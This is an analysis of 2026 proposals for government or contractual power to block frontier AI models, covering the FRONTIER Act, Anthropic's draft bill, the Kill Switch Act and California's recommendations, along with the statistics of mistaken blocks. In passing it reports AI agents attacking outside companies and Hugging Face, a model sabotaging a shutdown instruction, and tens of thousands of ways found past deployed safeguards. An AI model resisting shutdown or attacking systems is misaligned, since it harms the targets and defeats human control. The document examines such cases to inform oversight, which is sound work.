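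Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, conclude that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI. The local votes support a narrower reading, because they were about regulating data centre construction and not about whether a government should stop an unsafe model. The industry lost 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The successful measures contained bans, temporary moratoriums, limits on energy use, and requirements for public approval of new projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

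The Talking Points Memo article by survey researchers also reports why people oppose data centres. In their August survey of 1,000 adults, 28 per cent mentioned environmental damage in their own words, 15 per cent the effect on their quality of life and 10 per cent higher utility costs. Only 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry.

Concerns about AI still seem to influence some of the opposition to data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that people who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57 per cent preferred a ban on local data centres to allowing them without AI rules, but support for the ban fell to 38 per cent when the alternative was allowing them with AI safeguards. The safeguards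 included both worker retraining and safety requirements, so the result does not show which of these reduced support for the ban.

A vote against a data centre also barely reduces the voter's own access to AI. Analysts cited in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* think the company could build in another state. The voter can then keep using its chatbot. The elections gave politicians a strong reason to regulate AI, but they did not test whether people would give up a model they use.

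### Why prevented harm earns little credit

The FDA's mistaken approvals are easier to see than its mistaken delays, but an AI body that withdraws a model already in use could face the opposite problem. Users notice immediately when they lose their coding assistant or medical adviser, and the developer can demonstrate what the model did well. If the withdrawal prevents a cyberattack, the public never sees the harm it avoided. If the body instead lets a dangerous model through, the harm may be obvious. The body can therefore be blamed for both kinds of error and get little credit for being right.

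Voters similarly undervalue preparation for natural disasters. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in US counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparation, although the researchers estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Blocking a model may be even less popular than preparing for a flood, because it takes away something people already have.

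### How a good test can produce mostly mistaken blocks

If dangerous models are rare, most blocks can be mistakes even when the tests work fairly well. Suppose a body examines 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. Its tests flag 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the harmless ones, and it blocks every model they flag. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

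| | Blocked | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The body catches four in five dangerous models, but only 40 of its 135 blocks, or about 30 per cent, are correct. In general, the share of correct blocks is:

d × s / [d × s + (1 − d) × f]

Here *d* is the share of models that are dangerous, *s* is the share of dangerous models that the tests flag, and *f* is the share of harmless models that they flag by mistake. Because there are 19 harmless models for every dangerous one, a small change in *f* makes a large difference:

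| Harmless models flagged by mistake | Total blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 135 | 30% |
| 5% | About 88 | 46% |
| 2% | 59 | 68% |
| 1% | About 50 | 81% |

The share of blocks that are correct depends just as much on how many models are dangerous. With the original tests, about 7 per cent of blocks would be correct if only 10 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, and 67 per cent if 200 were.

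The body could retest every flagged model and block only those that fail twice. If the two tests made their errors independently, it would block about 42 models, and 77 per cent of those blocks would be correct. But it would release 18 dangerous models instead of 10, and the share of correct blocks would rise less if the tests shared weaknesses.

A blocking policy can be worthwhile even if many of its blocks are mistaken. In the original example, the body wrongly blocks 95 harmless models to stop 40 dangerous ones. This is worthwhile if the harm from an average dangerous model would be more than about 2.4 times the benefit of an average harmless one. For a model that could help cause an epidemic, the ratio might be far higher. A mistaken block also does less harm if the developer can soon return with better evidence and release the model.

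The public would find it hard to judge this from the record, which would show 135 blocked models that hurt nobody, with no sign of which 40 were dangerous, and up to 10 released models that caused harm. A real body would also handle fewer cases. If it examined 20 frontier models a year with the same tests, it would block two or three, and on average fewer than one of those blocks would be correct. It would need many years to build a convincing record, and one famous mistake could damage its reputation in the meantime.

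### The evidence behind a drug refusal and an AI block

A drug regulator usually bases its decision on one or more large controlled trials. Researchers assign patients at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment and decide in advance which result will count as success. The trial measures what happens to patients, and its results remain useful for years because the drug's chemical composition does not change.

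Evaluators usually measure what an AI model can do, then have to infer what people might do with it. If a model explains a laboratory procedure better than an expert, that ability is worrying, but evaluators can't tell from the result how many users could carry out the procedure or would want to. This inference is one source of false alarms. Nobody could ethically run a controlled trial that released a dangerous model to see how many people it harmed.

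Testers can also miss an ability that a model has. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one testing configuration unless it explains how testers drew out the ability. The paper cites Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, which observed that models often succeed at tasks they failed without tools when testers give them better support. A developer and a regulator could therefore test the same model competently and reach opposite conclusions.

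*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the science of these evaluations "not fully mature" and warns that most of them tend to underestimate the worst risks. It cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways to get past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that tests of AI agents' reliability lack common standards and that some faults may appear only in real use. These weaknesses give a developer grounds to dispute almost any result, although they mainly suggest that testers miss dangers and do not show that regulators would block too many models.

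Good behaviour in testing is also limited evidence that a model is safe. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 3,000 independent and representative requests, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its true rate of dangerous answers is below about 1 in 1,000. At just under that rate, a model that handles 100 million requests a day would give nearly 100,000 dangerous answers daily. A regulator that demanded proof of near-perfect safety might have to refuse every model.

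An AI regulator would also have less time than the FDA. A drug company can spend years on a trial because it may sell the drug for decades, but developers replace leading AI models within months, so a model might be obsolete by the time researchers had settled a dispute about a test. The regulator would often have to act on weaker evidence than the FDA uses, or act too late.

### Making correct blocks visible

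Published reasons would let outsiders check whether a block was justified. Americans seem to want them, since 89 per cent of Verasight's respondents supported making companies disclose their safety-test results. When the FDA kept its drug refusal letters confidential, companies did not always tell the public why their drugs had been refused. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2015) compared 61 of these letters with the companies' announcements. For 11 letters the company issued no press release, and for another 13 the release mentioned none of the FDA's reasons. Seven letters raised concerns about higher death rates among treated patients, but only one company mentioned this to the public. The FDA began publishing such letters in 2025.

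Even if an AI oversight body had to keep dangerous details secret, it could publish the type of danger, the testing method, the threshold the model crossed and what the developer must fix. Vetted scientists could examine the rest and say publicly whether they agreed with the block. The public would then have to trust the scientists instead of the body, which helps only if people consider the scientists independent of both the government and the developer.

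A later review could supply the evidence missing on the day of the block. Independent testers could re-examine the blocked model after a year, with better methods and less need for secrecy, and publish how many past blocks they now considered correct. They should also review a sample of approved models, because a body that looked only at its blocks could improve its score by blocking fewer models, and so miss more dangers. The body would have to accept some embarrassment, since an honest review in the example would find that 70 per cent of its blocks were mistakes. It would therefore have to explain beforehand why that rate could be acceptable.

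People can also judge a block by what happens when a similar model is released elsewhere. If the foreign model caused a disaster, the AI body might gain the kind of credit that the FDA gained from thalidomide. If it caused no harm, critics would cite it as proof that the block was unnecessary, though a real but unlikely danger might not have occurred yet.

Incident reports would make such comparisons more systematic. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several proposals to require them, including a framework by Senator Maria Cantwell that would make developers promptly report loss of control over autonomous agents, dangerous cyber abilities and failures of critical safeguards. Reports of near misses are especially useful because they reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses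 in aviation since 1976. Because NASA does not regulate airlines, pilots have less reason to fear punishment for reporting.

More reports of incidents could increase fear of AI without increasing loyalty to the body that oversees it, especially if the body had approved the models involved. The reports would help its reputation most when they described the same fault that had led it to block another model. They would also help researchers estimate how many models are dangerous, which they need to know to tell what share of the blocks are mistakes.

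## Designs for an AI body with power to block

Nobody knows how many frontier models are dangerous, so anyone who designs a blocking body has to guess how often it will need its powers and how much proof it should need to use them. Legislators, companies and researchers made very different guesses in 2026. None of their proposals had become law by late November, and any bill that Congress does not pass before its new term begins on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced.

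### The main proposals

The leading bipartisan bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the US government halt a model. Under Section 8, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed private evaluator, which would have to refer any such risk it found to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's rules on transparency, audits and incident reports but omits the Secretary's emergency power.

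Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The judge could do so only for an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic is one of the companies the bill would regulate, and it has an obvious reason to want a judge to check the department that restricted its models in June.

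Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require developers to give the US National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before releasing it, MeriTalk reports. Gottheimer said the voluntary review that President Trump created in June "lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). An older Senate bill would have the Energy Department run standardised tests, some classified, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

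Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security act only after something had gone wrong. The much stricter Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring.

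| Proposal | Who decides | What must be true | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Release goes ahead |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | An imminent threat of similar size | Release goes ahead |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | The model could enable serious cyber threats, or chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Release goes ahead after the deadline |
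| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A serious incident has already happened | Model keeps running |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, by statute | The model fits the definition of superintelligence | Release stays illegal |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control | Release goes ahead |

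### How much danger is enough

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft use nearly the same numbers, but they differ in wording that could decide a case. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to deaths, injuries or damage on the required scale. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". The Secretary would therefore have to show only that the model's release was about to create a serious chance of an attack, not that an attack was coming. The News International describes Anthropic's draft as requiring an imminent threat of the deaths or damage themselves. A judge who read it that way might want evidence that somebody was preparing an attack, which the government would rarely have before a release.

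The harm must also come from a single incident. If a model carried out 10,000 separate thefts of $200,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single theft would be large enough to qualify.

The FRONTIER Act excludes dangers from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, but it does not count answers from other AI models as publicly accessible information. This exclusion therefore would not have helped Anthropic in June, when it argued that rival models could find the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. The company could still have tried to rely on another clause, which covers help with a cyberweapon only if the help is "not publicly available".

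Critics can fairly suspect a developer that proposes such a high threshold for itself, but Anthropic's numbers are similar to those already in California's 2025 AI safety law, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains. Anthropic has also publicly described a lower standard. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 October, it wrote that the government should be able to ask a court to block a model when a review finds "a serious risk", CNA reported.

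The AI Kill Switch Act sets lower thresholds of ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage from behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend. Some incidents count even if nobody is hurt, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down. But the incident must occur outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill might therefore not cover an event like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, so it could apply to such a model if the Secretary showed that the potential harm was large enough.

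Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly by what a model can do: speed up AI research, break into secured systems, and keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. The ban could cover systems that developers already use for research if a model had to meet only one of these criteria. If it had to meet all of them, a very dangerous model might escape the ban because people could still switch it off.

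None of the numerical thresholds specifies how much benefit could justify a risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would leave that judgment, which is partly about values, to a private evaluator hired by the developer. The evaluator would have to decide whether the developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

### When nobody acts

The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

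This rule protects developers from a slow agency, but it makes the number of reviewers very important. Under the rules MeriTalk describes, the NSA's reviewers could not restart the clock by asking for more evidence, as Frances Kelsey could at the FDA. An administration that disliked the law could also let models through by leaving reviewer posts empty.

Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The NSA is used to handling secret evidence, but it also breaks into foreign computer systems to collect intelligence. It may therefore value the same model abilities that it has to treat as dangerous.

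The FRONTIER Act would allow the Commerce Secretary to issue emergency orders but would not require it. If an evaluator reported a dangerous model and the Secretary did nothing, the release would go ahead. The Secretary would have to send Congress every emergency order within three days, but the section on these orders does not require the Secretary to report warnings that led to no order. State attorneys general who sign up could receive some of the evaluators' referrals, which might at least make inaction embarrassing.

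Sanders and Casar avoid this problem by making the pause the default. Their bill also meets the democratic objection better than the other designs do, because elected legislators would impose the pause themselves. But the pause would last until politicians set up the agency, so delay would favour anyone who wanted no advanced AI at all.

### Hearings and courts

A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer as soon as the developer received it. The Secretary would normally have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger was too urgent. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and carry the burden of proof. But the Secretary, or an officer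 the Secretary chose, would conduct the hearing.

A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the Secretary could not repeat it on the same facts. A longer block would require a final order with written findings, which would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings. The developer could go to court only after a final order, unless it claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. When reviewing the order, the court would decide whether it was reasonable and lawful, not whether the judge would have made the same decision.

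These rules would let a Secretary block a model for 45 days and then let the order lapse without ever defending it before a judge. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a similar order could end without judicial review. The bill would still improve on the June procedure by requiring every order to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary would also have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift an order.

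The AI Kill Switch Act gives the developer 48 hours to ask for reconsideration while the order stays in force. If the department does not reply within five days, the request counts as refused. The developer can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days, without waiting for a second order.

| Proposal | How long a block or review lasts | How the developer can object | Who can dismiss the decision-maker |
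|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Hearing at Commerce; a court only after a final order | The president |
| Anthropic's draft | As the judge orders | In court, before the judge rules | Nobody at will; Congress can impeach a judge |
| American AI Security Act | Review of 30 days, extendable by 30 | No appeal reported | The president |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No fixed limit | Petition to the department; federal appeals court | The president |
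| California's recommendations | Until the danger has passed | In court, after the order takes effect | Depends on the law that the state passes |

### Penalties, evasion and dismissal

Violating an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, half the maximum in the Kill Switch bill. Neither fine might be enough to deter the richest developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed someone else to, could also go to prison for up to ten years. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna plans a separate bill with criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorised systems.

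The FRONTIER Act also includes provisions to prevent circumvention. An order would bind anyone who knew about it and helped the developer to continue, which should include a cloud provider running its own copy. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by making small changes and selling the model under another name. The Kill Switch bill addresses a different kind of evasion by requiring the government to verify each shutdown, for example through an inspection.

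The president can dismiss the heads of all three federal agencies in these plans, and Trump dismissed an NSA director in April 2025. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary for AI Security, but the Commerce Secretary would appoint this official and could ignore their advice.

A federal judge has far more protection, but under Anthropic's draft could act only if the Commerce Department asked. The judge's independence would therefore help a developer that the president wanted to punish, but not the public if the president wanted to spare a friendly company.

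### California's emergency order

In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the largest developers to build a kill switch. Two years later, after AI agents had attacked outside companies, he ordered state agencies to recommend how California could require one. Their report of 16 November 2026, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes letting state officials halt a model immediately and having a judge review the decision afterwards.

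According to UA.News, the officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and cancel the order once the immediate danger had passed. If one autonomous agent was attacking a bank, they might have to disable that agent and leave the rest of the service running. This partly addresses an objection from Anthropic, which told Newsom that it opposed kill switches for whole models and preferred to cut off a particular agent or customer. But narrow measures require detailed technical knowledge, which an official with an hour to decide may not have.

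After every order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate what happened and update its safety guidance. This review could show whether the order was justified and give the state a record that the public could judge. It would be less convincing if the same office had issued the order. No federal proposal described here includes a comparable review.

The report also proposes that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to developers. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories so that the laboratories would keep working with them. The FRONTIER Act lets developers choose their evaluators. To counter the pressure, it revokes an evaluator's licence if models it verified prove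 inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That may make evaluators more honest, or lead them to report every doubt to protect themselves.

The recommendations bind nobody until legislators act. California's legislators return on 7 December, and Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January. Congress might also intervene. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports for AI developers. It does not mention state shutdown powers, so California might keep the power to halt a model but lose its sources of evidence for doing so. A revised outline that Trahan published on 19 November would preserve stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reports that no bill text has followed.

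### A stop power by contract

A developer could give an outsider the power to stop its models without waiting for a new law. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose doing this in three stages. Developers would first publish who holds each power inside the company and how long they spend building and checking their models. They would then sign a contract that lets an outside supervisor stop a model. Legislation would eventually make the arrangement permanent.

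The supervisor would read a full record of every important decision, including who challenged it and how the company responded. The public would see a summary that named the person responsible. The company could keep evidence secret, but it could never hide that the record existed, and it would have to give a reason and a time limit for whatever it withheld. The supervisor would keep objectors' names confidential so that junior employees could object safely.

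Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the arrangement mainly by how many decisions changed after a challenge, not by how many models were blocked. This avoids rewarding a supervisor for blocking models needlessly. But a company could inflate the number of changed decisions by preparing bad plans that it was willing to change.

A court could enforce the contract, but normally only if one of the parties sued. The supervisor would also need a term that the developer could not easily cut short. Most developers will hesitate to sign while their competitors are free to release similar models, which may be why Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only for the first stage now.

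### An international agency

Neither a contract nor an American statute would bind a developer in China. Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have called for common safety protocols, compulsory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency for frontier AI. In an opinion article in IPS Journal, a former OECD official describes this agency as setting standards and coordinating a collective response when AI systems cross dangerous thresholds. This is a weaker power than blocking a model, since national governments would still have to give the orders.

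The article recommends adding an emergency mechanism and borrowing the "consensus minus one" rule from the OECD's work against bribery, under which a country cannot veto an assessment of itself alone. The rule would have prevented a single government from paralysing the agency, as the United States did to the WTO's Appellate Body. But a country with one loyal ally could still block a decision, and approving a critical report is much easier than making a powerful state withdraw a model.

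Governments have created international bodies quickly after a shock, as they did with the International Energy Agency in the 1970s. The article also includes a discouraging example, the 15 per cent global minimum tax on companies, which the United States abandoned when Trump returned to office. According to the article, the few countries with AI ministries have given them no power to investigate or punish companies. Until more countries have effective national bodies, an international agency would have few partners able to carry out its decisions.

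### A biological danger ten days before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in ten days. An outside evaluator finds that the model can guide people with no training in biology through a crucial step in making a dangerous virus. No public source explains this step, so publishing the evidence would reveal it. The developer replies that few users could do the laboratory work and that its filters stop most such requests.

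The AI Kill Switch Act would not apply, because nothing has happened yet. The table compares four other designs, with time counted from the day of the finding. It assumes the developer gave the model to the NSA 20 days before the finding.

| Design | Who can stop the release | When | What the public learns at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Soon after the referral, which is due by day 3 | Possibly nothing, since Commerce has to publish only final orders |
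| Anthropic's draft | Judge | Before day 10, if Commerce files quickly | Probably that the government has gone to court |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | By day 10, when it can extend its review to day 40 | Probably nothing |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues' contract | Outside supervisor | The same day, if the contract covers this danger | Who made the decision and whether anyone challenged it |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have about a week after the referral to issue an order. That is enough time to hear the developer briefly first, so lack of time would be a weak excuse for not doing so. The developer could accept the result if the order named a test that an improved filter had to pass, and if the government had recently treated a competitor the same way. The public would have to trust a politician who could not show the evidence. Members of Congress from both parties could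 help, since they would receive the order within three days, with any secret material in a classified annex.

The judge in Anthropic's draft would offer the developer the fairest hearing. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day or so and examine secret evidence in private, and the developer would already have access to its own model. But the judge would probably know little biology and would have to choose between two sets of experts. The judge might also rule against a block without settling the scientific dispute, because the legal threshold is high and the evaluator has found a dangerous ability but no planned attack. The developer could then release the model and advertise its court victory.

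The NSA would have the easiest legal task, since it would not need to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. It could extend the review and recommend a stronger filter. The developer's engineers might respect the agency's expertise, although biology is not its main field. The public would have little basis for judging the decision except the agency's reputation. If the NSA had finished its review before the evaluator made the discovery, it might have no clear way to reopen the case.

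The contractual supervisor could act fastest. The developer would have a strong reason to accept the decision, because it had agreed to the rules before knowing which model they would block, and its employees might find that persuasive too. The public would learn more from the published summary than from the NSA's silence, but no voter or legislature would have authorised the supervisor. A rival without such a contract could release an equally dangerous model the next day.

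### The price of speed and of a high threshold

A hearing that ends before a model's launch does little harm to public safety, because the public cannot yet use the model. The danger is that the developer can release the model while the two sides are still arguing. A law could prevent this by postponing any launch for two weeks after an evaluator's referral, while a judge heard the case. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to a precedent in stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices move by a preset amount. However, an evaluator could impose an expensive delay by mistake, and developers would have more reason to hire one that rarely raised alarms.

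Once millions of people are using a model, a hearing before blocking it may take too long. This makes an immediate order easier to defend, but a mistaken one costs more. A developer whose blocked model brought in $45 million a day would lose about $2 billion in revenue over the 45 days of a provisional order, before any court could review it. California's recommendations offer a better compromise here, because the order would take effect at once and the developer could go to a judge the same day.

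A high threshold reassures developers and makes it harder for a president to punish a company over a minor fault. But an agency that can act only against catastrophes may go years without using its power, so neither it nor the public learns whether the power works. The FRONTIER Act makes this worse by requiring the Secretary to show an imminent catastrophic risk for every measure, even restricting a single feature or group of users. A lower standard for narrow, temporary restrictions would let the agency gain experience with decisions that burden developers less.

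A high threshold may not protect developers if officials can use other laws instead. The FRONTIER Act would make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who cited espionage or a smaller danger could still try export controls, as Lutnick did in June. According to The News International, Anthropic's draft would prevent this by barring every other department, agency or officer from suspending a model. If the clause is that broad, however, no federal agency could order the suspension of a model that threatened to kill 40 people.
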